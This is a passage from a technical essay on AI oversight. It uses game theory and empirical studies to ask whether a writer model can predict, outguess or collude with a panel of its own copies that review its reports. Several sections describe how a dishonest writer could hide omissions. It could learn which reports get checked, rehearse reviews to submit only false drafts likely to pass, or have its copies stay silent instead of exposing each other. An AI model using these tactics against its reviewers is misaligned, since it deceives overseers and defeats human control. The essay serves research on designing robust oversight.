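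| Nachbar | Repeated play and beliefs that cover a varied set of strategies | Approximate | An optimal opponent may use a strategy outside that set |

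## Games between players with limited computation

An overseer who doesn't have time to check every report has to choose some, and a dishonest writer tries to guess which ones. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Under the earlier stakes, the writer gains 1 if a false report passes and loses 9 if the overseer catches it. If a check always finds the missing letter, checking a random 10% of reports reduces the writer's average gain from a false report to zero. At 11%, the writer loses an average of 0.1 per false report.

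The writer gains nothing more from knowing the rate, since this calculation already assumes that it knows it. But if it knew which reports the overseer would check, it could cheat on the 89 in every 100 that go unchecked and gain 89. Partial knowledge would also help. If the writer learned that the overseer checks only companies with foreign subsidiaries, which make up half of the total, it could cheat on all the others and gain 50.

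### Announcing the odds

The overseer can even benefit if the writer knows its odds of checking. Suppose the overseer loses 1 by checking a report and 20 by leaving a false one unchecked. If both sides choose at the same time, complete honesty is not stable, because an overseer facing an honest writer would do better never to check, and the writer would then start to cheat. In equilibrium, the overseer checks 10% of reports and the writer falsifies 5%. The overseer then loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average by leaving a report unchecked, the same as by checking it, so its average loss is 1 per report however often it checks.

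If the overseer announces that it will check 11% of reports and cannot go back on this, the writer's best response is to be honest. The overseer then pays only 0.11 per report, about a ninth as much. Game theorists call this advantage the value of commitment. But once the writer is honest, every check looks like a waste of money. Software can make the promise credible if it picks reports at random and checks them without asking anyone.

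The software needs only the secret key described earlier to make the draws. It checks a report if the number it computes from the key and the report falls in the lowest 11% of the range. Greater computing power helps the writer very little. If the best attack is to try keys one at a time, a writer that can search a million times faster in effect shortens a 128-bit key to 108 bits.

Without a key, an overseer may develop habits that even a simple opponent can exploit. *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023) models a ranger and a poacher as automata with little memory. Each estimates how often the other went to each site over the last M rounds, then goes to the site with the highest expected payoff. A poacher using this method will soon detect a ranger's preference for the river. If the ranger instead uses a key to choose sites at random, the poacher can learn only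 the probability that the ranger will visit each site.

A shared key also helps the copies avoid duplicating work. Suppose each of the ten copies opens one of twenty folders. Any given folder has a 40% chance of being opened if the copies choose independently, and a 50% chance if they all choose different folders. With a penalty of 1.2 for a false report, the writer would gain 0.12 on average if the copies chose independently, but lose 0.1 if they all chose different folders. In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), players who want to punish another player use a similar method. They generate coordinated moves from a secret random seed, and use public-key encryption to hide the coordination from a target with limited computation.

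### Solving the game instead of simulating the players

Christiano suggested that a writer that cannot simulate the copies would have to work out the equilibria of the game between them. This is easy in a small game. Suppose the writer can leave out either the side letter, which gains it 3 if undetected, or an overdue invoice, which gains it 1 if undetected. A detected omission gains it nothing, and the overseer has time to open only one of the two folders. If the overseer opens the correspondence folder with probability p, leaving out the letter is worth 3(1 − p) and leaving out the invoice is worth p. These are equal when p = 3/4, and either omission is then worth 0.75.

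This game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Linear programming, a standard method of optimization, can solve much larger zero-sum games. Let a(i, j) be the writer's payoff from omission j when the overseer makes check i. The overseer chooses a probability p(i) for each check so as to make v as small as possible, subject to

Σᵢ p(i) a(i, j) ≤ v for every omission j.

The computation needed grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table, but the table can be enormous. Ten copies can choose ten documents out of 3,000 in about 10^28 ways. If the writer leaves out just one document, however, only each document's chance of being among the ten matters. The problem then has 3,000 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily.

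A writer can therefore sometimes solve the game instead of simulating the copies, but it learns only the odds, which a well-prepared overseer could safely publish. In the two-folder game, a writer that knows only the odds averages 0.75. If it could foresee each draw, it would always omit whichever document was in the unopened folder, and average 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5.

Games that are not zero-sum can be much harder to solve. An honest writer and the overseer both want the overseer to approve true reports, so their game is not zero-sum, and if each copy has its own reward, it has more than ten players. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Most computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm solves every problem in this class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie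 Deng extended the result to games with two players. Later work suggested that the difficulty persists in infinitely repeated games with more than two players, but *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* showed that players with limited computation can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium of these games if they can remember earlier rounds and use encryption.

A hard game would not necessarily favor the copies argument. The writer could not compute an equilibrium, but neither could the copies, so nothing would guarantee that they play anything close to one. They would do whatever their training leads them to do, and the writer could try to learn their behavior from past reviews.

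A game can also have several equilibria. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011) gives an example in which two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In equilibrium, they both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or each choose their own favorite with probability 2/3. Neither can work out which equilibrium to expect just by solving the game. A writer whose overseer consists of its own copies may have a better idea, because the solution that seems natural to the writer may also seem natural to the copies.

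Bowling and Veloso also show that equilibria can disappear when players are limited, for example when they can't randomize. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some other choice, so the game has no equilibrium if neither player can randomize. An overseer that always opens the same folders in the same circumstances has this limitation.

### The regress of mutual modeling

To choose a best response, a player has to predict an opponent that may be predicting the player. If each player simulates the other by running its program, the simulations never end. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups Westley has poisoned from what Westley would expect Vizzini to think.

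*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) avoids the regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Each question specifies a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p and "no" if the probability is below p, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

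The program Defy, which does the opposite of whatever is predicted, no longer causes a contradiction. Suppose it asks the oracle whether it has more than a 50% chance of outputting 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Either definite answer would be wrong, so the only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer by tossing a fair coin. Defy then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

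Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve a problem about learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and respond optimally. The proof requires each player to initially assign at least a small probability, or "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others actually use. Nachbar's results showed that this condition is hard to meet, because the best response to beliefs about a set of strategies often lies outside the set.

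In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one set of strategies contains those that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. If a player believes that the other player's strategy is in this set, their best responses are in it too. This is no longer true if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Using a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player uses.

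Even so, players who don't know the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player is nearly certain that if it changes its usual play, it will never earn anything again. The player who wins on matches could then play heads, heads, tails forever while the other always plays heads. The first would win two thirds of the rounds, and the second would never find out that it could do better. Players avoid this outcome if they regularly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is, and act on it for a while.

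Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a proof for repeated games with known rules and show that the players don't need to know that the others are also Bayesian.

These results show that agents can model each other without contradiction, but not that they can do so with little computation. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. The best available method produces answers that eventually settle down, but without any sign of when they have. It searches through tables of provisional answers, and there are about 10^30 possible tables for the first ten questions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the approach excellent but calls its unbounded computation a serious limitation. The players also need to use the same oracle.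 Even these ideal reasoners end up predicting odds of about 50% when they play matching pennies and know the rules.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The agents start out expecting the world to have a short description. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so each agent expects others to resemble it to some extent. The paper gives AI systems built from the same base model as one example of similar agents. The theory again uses reflective oracles, but its basic idea supports the shortcut described earlier, in which the writer uses its own reaction to a report as a first guess at its copies' reactions.

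### How much larger a machine must be to outguess another

Game theorists often model limited players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. For example, an automaton needs only two states to cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied zero-sum games repeated forever, where players care only about their average payoff. He asked how many more states a player needs to exploit an opponent with n states.

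The larger automaton's advantage disappears as n grows if its number of states is only a fixed power of n, such as n² or n^10. The smaller player can protect itself by secretly drawing a random sequence of n moves and repeating it. Suppose it does this in matching pennies with n = 1,000, against an opponent with a million states. From any given starting state, the opponent has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of guessing 600 or more of the next 1,000 moves. The chance that it could do this well from at least one of its million states is therefore at most about 0.2%.

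An exponentially larger automaton can beat a small one. It plays long enough to identify which of the possible small automata it faces, then switches to a response prepared for that one. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that in matching pennies, an opponent needs about 2^n states to predict nearly every move of an n-state player, or about 10^301 states when n = 1,000.

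A team of ten falls short of this threshold. A machine with b bits of memory can be in at most 2^b states, so one with ten times as much memory can be in at most (2^b)^10. Ten automata with n states each likewise have n^10 combined states. By Ben-Porath's theorem, being larger by this much gives almost no benefit in a long game against an opponent that randomizes in secret. This protects the overseer from a writer with more memory, but it also lets a dishonest writer hide its omissions from a team of ten.

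Some of the theorem's assumptions may not hold in oversight. A single loss has no effect on an average over infinitely many rounds, but approving one false report can do real damage. Ben-Porath also limits the size of the machines but not the computation used to choose them. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the larger player cannot read the smaller one's table of states. In oversight, the writer has the same weights as the copies, so the copies' random sequence must come from somewhere other than those weights.

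*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) argues that equal computing power can cause a different problem. In its model, each player commits to a sequence of moves that repeats with a fixed period, and a longer period represents more computing power. Suppose both players in matching pennies have a period of two. Whatever sequence one player chooses, the other can choose one that wins every round, so one of them always wants to change. If the periods are instead two and three, every move in one sequence meets every move in the other equally often. The player with a period of two can then alternate heads and tails and win exactly half the rounds, whatever the other does.

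Li and Deng proved that extremely powerful players can approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player game if their periods differ slightly, but may fail to if their periods are identical. If players can pretend to be weaker than they are, matching pennies has no equilibrium. But the players in this model cannot randomize in secret, so the problem need not affect an overseer with a key.

### Teams that coordinate in plain sight

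If the copies can't share a key in private, they have to coordinate through actions that the writer can see. In *Online Concealed Correlation and Bounded Rationality*, Neyman and Bavly (2014) proved that a team can sometimes hide its coordination from an opponent who sees every move. During the game, "strong" players, who can use more complex strategies than the opponent, direct the moves of "weak" players, who are limited to simpler ones. The result holds both for finite automata and for players that remember only a fixed number of recent rounds.

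This is probably the closest formal match to a team of copies, because the weak players remain unpredictable to a stronger opponent. But they need help from players who are stronger than that opponent. A panel of identical copies has no such player, unless the human or additional software takes that role.

*Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) shows that in some games, a team can secretly coordinate even against an opponent that remembers as many rounds as each member does, and so hold it below the payoff it could guarantee itself in a single round. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) proves that the amount of such coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the team's memory to the opponent's. If the writer remembers a hundred times as many rounds as the copies, the limit is one hundredth of what it is for players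 with equal memory.

A team of automata is also less complex than its number of joint states suggests. In *The complexity of interacting automata*, Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2015) found that a pair of coordinated automata with m states each behaves, in some respects, like a single automaton with around m log m states. For m = 1,000, that is on the order of ten thousand states, while the pair has a million joint states.

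These theorems describe long games in which the players repeatedly see each other's moves, whereas a panel may review each report only once. A developer can also give the copies a secret key, so they have little need to coordinate in public. The results may matter more as a warning that a writer and its copies could use the same methods to coordinate against a human who reads everything they write.

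### When the ability to model the judge backfires

The AI researcher Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent does worse because it can simulate the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking only a closed box and taking both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

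In Drescher's version, known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor exactly. The predictor has much less, but it can reason about the agent's design. The agent runs the simulation, learns what is in the closed box, and takes both boxes, because this gives it $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, since an agent that reasons this way will take both boxes whatever it finds. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

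Something similar can happen in oversight. Suppose an overseer studies the writer's design and decides whether to trust the writer with major accounts or only minor ones. The writer's payoffs are as follows.

| Writer's choice | Major accounts | Minor accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 10 | 0 |
| False report | 11 | 1 |

A writer that can work out the overseer's decision in advance will treat it as settled and write a false report, which earns the writer 1 more either way. An overseer that understands this will give that writer only minor accounts, so the writer earns 1. A writer that stays honest whatever it predicts will get major accounts and earn 10.

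Honesty can be the better policy even if the overseer is not very accurate. If the overseer judges the writer's policy correctly with probability q, an honest writer gets 10q on average and a dishonest one gets 11 − 10q, so honesty is better when q is above 55%. Training that rewards whole policies according to these payoffs would then favor honest writers, even ones that could predict the overseer perfectly. But the overseer must be judging how the writer will actually behave, because a dishonest writer that can appear honest during the assessment gets 11.

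### Why copies might side with the writer

So far, the copies have been trying to catch the writer, but whether they try may depend on their incentives. Suppose two copies of a model each write a false report and then review each other's. A writer gets 2 if nobody exposes its omission, and a reviewer gets a bounty of 1 for exposing one. The table gives the first copy's payoff, followed by the second's.

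| First copy | Second copy stays silent | Second copy exposes the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Exposes the omission | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy does better by exposing the other, whatever the other does. In standard game theory, both therefore expose each other, which benefits the developer, although the copies would both have preferred mutual silence.

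*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the same payoffs to show how programs can escape the dilemma when they can read each other's code. The simplest method is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players use it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one program's code is enough to end the cooperation. A developer could therefore prevent this kind of cooperation between a model and its reviewer by using an earlier version of the model as the reviewer.

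Critch's own method tolerates such differences. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This is counterintuitive because each seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the puzzle got it wrong at first.

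1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. This reasoning depends only on the programs' code, so it can itself be turned into a proof that "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that any standard proof system that can prove such a statement about P can also prove P.
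5. The proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it.

The ordinary theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length and used it to show that many different programs will cooperate with each other if they follow a similar rule of fairness. An opponent that defects can never exploit these programs.

Today's AI systems are unlikely to collude in this way, because nobody knows how to write short proofs about what a large neural network will do. Another way to collude is for a program to simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a way to stop this. Before choosing, the players watch a simulation of themselves playing the game, in which the simulated players watch a simulation too,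 and so on. At each level, there is a 1% chance that no further simulation is run.

None of the players can tell whether they are real, and only the real players' choices determine the payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, in which cooperation can be an equilibrium. For example, players could cooperate unless someone has defected in a simulation they have watched. With the payoffs given earlier, a player who defects has a 1% chance of being real and earning 3. Otherwise the player is simulated, its defection leads the players above it to defect, and the payoff is 1. Defecting therefore earns 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. The same threats can also support extortion, in which one player forces the other to accept an unfair share.

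This method needs 99 nested simulations on average, so a writer without enough compute to simulate even ten copies can't use it. But copies may be able to cooperate without simulating each other. The agents studied by Meulemans and colleagues treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two identical agents of this kind face the same prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate.

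Silence can look better even if the copies don't resemble each other perfectly. Suppose a copy believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability r. It expects a payoff of 2r from staying silent and 3 − 2r from exposing the omission, so silence looks better if r is above 3/4. A copy that considers only the effects of its choice, and ignores what that choice suggests about the other copy's, will still expose the omission. The copies argument depends on other copies being hard to simulate, but reasoning from resemblance takes almost no computation.

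The developer can make collusion less attractive by raising the bounty. If the bounty is b, silence looks better only if r is above (b + 2)/4. At a bounty of 2, even copies that are certain to choose alike gain nothing by staying silent. But a bounty this large would tempt copies to invent omissions, so the overseer would have to verify every accusation before paying. Verification is easy in the accounts case because the accuser can produce the side letter.

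## How well one model predicts a team of its copies

Suppose the developer adds an eleventh copy to the panel so that votes cannot tie, and each copy independently approves a particular false report with probability 0.7. A writer that guesses "approve" is right about any one copy 70% of the time. If the majority decides, the report passes when at least six copies approve it. The probability of that is

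Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k) ≈ 0.92,

where the sum runs over k from 6 to 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of eleven. Voting therefore makes the panel much easier to predict than any of its members.

Voting can also make deception worthwhile. Under the earlier stakes, where the writer gains 1 from a false approval and loses 9 if caught, the writer of this report would lose 2 on average in front of a single copy but gain about 0.2 in front of all eleven. The randomness of a single verdict deterred the writer, and voting removes most of that randomness. Voting helps the overseer when each copy is more likely to reject a false report than approve it. If each copy approves a false report with probability 0.3, the panel approves it only 8% of the time.

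The developer could require all eleven copies to approve. The first report would then pass only 2% of the time, but if each copy approves an honest report with probability 0.95, the panel would also reject 43% of honest reports.

### Estimating the vote from a few reviews

The writer doesn't know that the probability is 0.7, but can estimate it by reviewing its own draft several times. If it uses the same material and instructions as the copies, each of its reviews is a random draw from the same distribution as their votes. The number of reviews it needs doesn't depend on the size of the panel.

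For example, suppose half of the writer's false drafts each have a 95% chance of approval by any one copy, and the other half have a 30% chance. The writer reviews each draft five times and submits only those that pass every time. The 95% drafts pass all five reviews 77% of the time and the 30% drafts only 0.2% of the time, so over 99% of the false drafts it submits are 95% drafts. A majority of eleven copies, or of a hundred, will almost certainly approve these.

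*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives some evidence that agreement between runs helps in choosing cases. Taking the majority answer of three runs of an AI agent raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, which then answered 54% to 62% of the questions. The study used agreement to predict whether an answer was correct, but a writer only has to predict whether its copies will approve, and agreement between its own reviews measures that more directly.

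A long search is harder to predict than a vote. Suppose each copy opens ten documents, choosing each one based on what it found in the last. If the writer predicts each choice correctly 90% of the time, it predicts the whole path only 35% of the time. But it can still predict the verdict if most paths lead to the same one. The search protects the overseer only when some likely paths reach the side letter and others miss it.

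### Why amplification needs a predictable team

Iterated amplification trains one model to give the answers that a team of its copies would give. This only works if a single model can learn to predict the team reasonably well. The copies argument requires that a single model can't learn to predict the team that well, or at least can't learn to predict the team's mistakes that well.

One way to measure the conflict is to compare three accuracies: A for one copy before training, T for a team of those copies, and S for one copy after it has learned from the team. The share of the team's advantage that the single model keeps is

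(S − A) / (T − A).

If the share is zero, amplification has failed. If it is 100%, one copy does as well as the old team, and the team's extra computation may no longer make the team hard to predict. But the developer can then build a new team from the improved copies, and the writer may again find the team hard to match.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, improved through a similar loop. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used the network to explore how the game might continue. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, which made the next search stronger.

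After 40 days of training, the network with search had an Elo rating of about 5,185, and the same network without search had one of about 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. It had still learned a great deal from the search, since it started from random play.

The ratings measure strength, not how well the network predicted the search. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, so a network that matched the search on most of them could still lose almost every game.

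### How much of a team's advantage one model keeps

A language model can learn to do in one attempt what previously took a team of its copies. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. They then trained the model to prefer the majority's reasoning, without telling it the correct answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using the best training method for each result.

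| Model | One copy before | Team before | One copy after | Team after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 7.7 | 32.4 | 23.5 | 46.5 | 64% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 27.9 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 52.9 | 129% |
| Phi, 4 billion | 34.6 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 49.9 | 29% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22.9 | 32.8 | 46.0 | 59.7 | 234% |

After training, both Llama models did better alone than their teams had before training. The Qwen and Phi models did not match their earlier teams on MATH or on the two other mathematics tests in the main comparison. In all twelve combinations of model and test, the team after training still outscored the single model after training by 5 to 23 points, and in six of them the gap was larger than before training. The experiments capped each answer at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have especially held back single copies, though the gains persisted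 in tests without the cap.

A model can also improve a lot by training on its own majority votes. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sampled 64 answers to each question and rewarded the model for matching the most common one. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a difficult competition, and its single answers became more accurate than the original model's vote of 64. The training used the test questions without their answers, but training on one mathematics test also improved results on others. On graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

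A model doesn't always improve by learning from debates between its own copies. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that training single models on debates raised their accuracy by 4.8% on average, leaving them slightly behind the debating teams. Many of these models learned from debates between larger models. Qwen3-8B scored 88.2% on school mathematics before learning from debates between its own copies, and between 86.4% and 88.5% afterwards, depending on the method and training data. Its score on medical questions did not improve much either. Luo and colleagues suggest that medical questions benefit less because they depend on specialised facts, which a debate between copies cannot supply if none of the copies knows them.

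Long reasoning can be hard to compress into a direct answer. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to give directly the answers they had previously reached in several steps. The methods they studied included one that splits a task into parts, solves each part and merges the results. The training worked for several methods, but according to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails*, it failed for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Some step-by-step procedures are easy to compress, though. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), training raised a small model's accuracy at adding numbers without writing out the steps from 0% to 94.7%.

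Retained accuracy measures only indirectly how well a model predicts a team. If a team and a model are each right on 80% of questions, they could agree on as few as 60%, which happens if they never miss the same question. A model that is more accurate than its old team must also disagree with it sometimes. This is dangerous if the old team is still the overseer, because the model may be able to work out both the right answer and the answer the team would give.

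### Whether models predict themselves better than others do

A model might also predict its copies from knowledge of its own tendencies. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have such knowledge in *Looking Inward*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about its own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be, without writing out any reasoning. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

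Further training then changed GPT-4o's behavior without explicitly teaching it about the change. Its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally simulate its reply and then identify the property it was asked to predict. A writer with this ability would automatically adjust its predictions when the developer updated it and its copies together.

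However, the models could not predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. A copy's verdict is a single word, but the copy may write pages of reasoning before reaching it. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Whether a model will change its answer is closer to what a writer needs to know about a panel it wants to persuade. The training didn't clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with themselves either.

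Later studies disagree about whether models have special access to their own behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and found that each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the evidence is mixed.

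The largest negative result comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured how often models gave in to pressure, lied, misused tools or showed other behaviors under various conditions, and asked the models to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and measured rates would mean the predictions tracked the rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they did not track them at all.

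| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's self-report from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's self-report after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same question about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seemed to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, but little about how each model differed from other assistants. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Training a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the predictions partly described how the model behaved before training. Similarly, if a writer learns to predict the copies on a panel and the developer then updates the panel, the writer's predictions could be out of date.

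But the writer can run a review instead of predicting how it would review. Blandfort and Pawar tried something similar. They ran models on newly generated scenarios that resembled the real ones, and the results had a correlation of only 0.14 with the models' behavior in the real scenarios. A rehearsal based on a guess about which folders the copies will open may therefore be much less informative than one that uses the material they will see.

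*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an argument that may explain some of the disagreement. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself, so it could have an advantage in predicting itself without any awareness of its own processing. Whether the advantage comes from similarity or self-awareness hardly matters for an overseer made of copies, because the copies are as similar to the writer as any model can be.

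### Predicting an older and weaker reviewer

Using an earlier model as the reviewer reduces that similarity. In a one-day experiment in 2026, an independent researcher tested whether newer models could imitate older ones' mistakes. On 105 multiple-choice mathematics questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, GPT-5.4 picked the same wrong option 24 times by default. When prompted to consider what errors GPT-4o was likely to make, it picked the same one 52 times, without writing out any reasoning.

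GPT-5.4 seemed to be imitating a weaker model in general rather than GPT-4o in particular. The researcher gave it questions on which two older models disagreed, and changed only the name of the model to imitate. GPT-5.4 kept the same answer 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 97% of the time, and on the mathematics questions it hardly imitated the older models' errors. It may have been unwilling to give wrong answers rather than unable to predict them.

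Letting the older models reason step by step made them much harder to imitate. Claude Haiku 3's accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 38% to 85%, above the 74% that GPT-5.4 achieved without reasoning. A reviewer that reasons at length could therefore be hard for a newer model to predict in a single pass. The experiment didn't test whether GPT-5.4 could predict the older models if it also had time to reason, as a model writing an accounts report would.

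### Errors that models share

Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors, and the rate for two closely related Llama models was 97%. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

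Correlated errors make a panel less useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for correlated votes given earlier, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time.

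The pattern holds in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

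A vote among copies of a single model can be worse than a single attempt. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested this on 198 difficult science questions. For two small models, voting was worse than a single attempt on 57% and 66% of the questions.

Shared errors also make judges too lenient towards similar models. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the standard for marking others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and several did this especially for models from their own company. This leniency resembles self-preference, where AI judges rate their own outputs too highly, but it can occur even if the judge doesn't recognise who wrote an answer or like its style. The judges also underestimated stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A panel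 of older copies could therefore penalise a newer writer for an honest report.

### False approvals that nobody planned

A writer can benefit from the copies' blind spots even if it doesn't predict anyone's behavior, deliberately cooperate with the copies or write text to fool an AI judge. Suppose the side letter uses an unusual phrase to allow returns, and the model misreads the phrase as routine in 80% of its runs. The writer misreads it and reports that the profit is secure. Each of the eleven copies reads the letter and has an 80% chance of making the same mistake, so the majority approves the report about 99% of the time. This is a false approval because the writer had access to the letter.

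If the developer trains on these verdicts, the error becomes more common, because the panel rewards the four runs in five that misread the phrase and penalises the one that reads it correctly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure in the voting method that Zuo and colleagues used, where a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows each round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such training can make a model worse at some problems that its majority vote originally got right, and attributes the decline to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

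Voting does less damage when the wrong answers differ from one another. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, an answer earned a reward if it matched the majority answer. Early on, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model gave so many different wrong answers that most of them didn't match the majority's wrong answer, and so rightly earned no reward. Voting does more damage when most copies share a misreading, because their wrong reports all match.

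Changing how the panel uses disagreement might prevent this failure. Even when each copy has an 80% chance of misreading the phrase, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the eleven reads it correctly. If that copy can show the phrase to the human, instead of just being outvoted, the human has a chance to reject the report. Making the panel harder to simulate would not prevent the failure, since the writer never simulates it.

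## What experiments show about misleading capable evaluators

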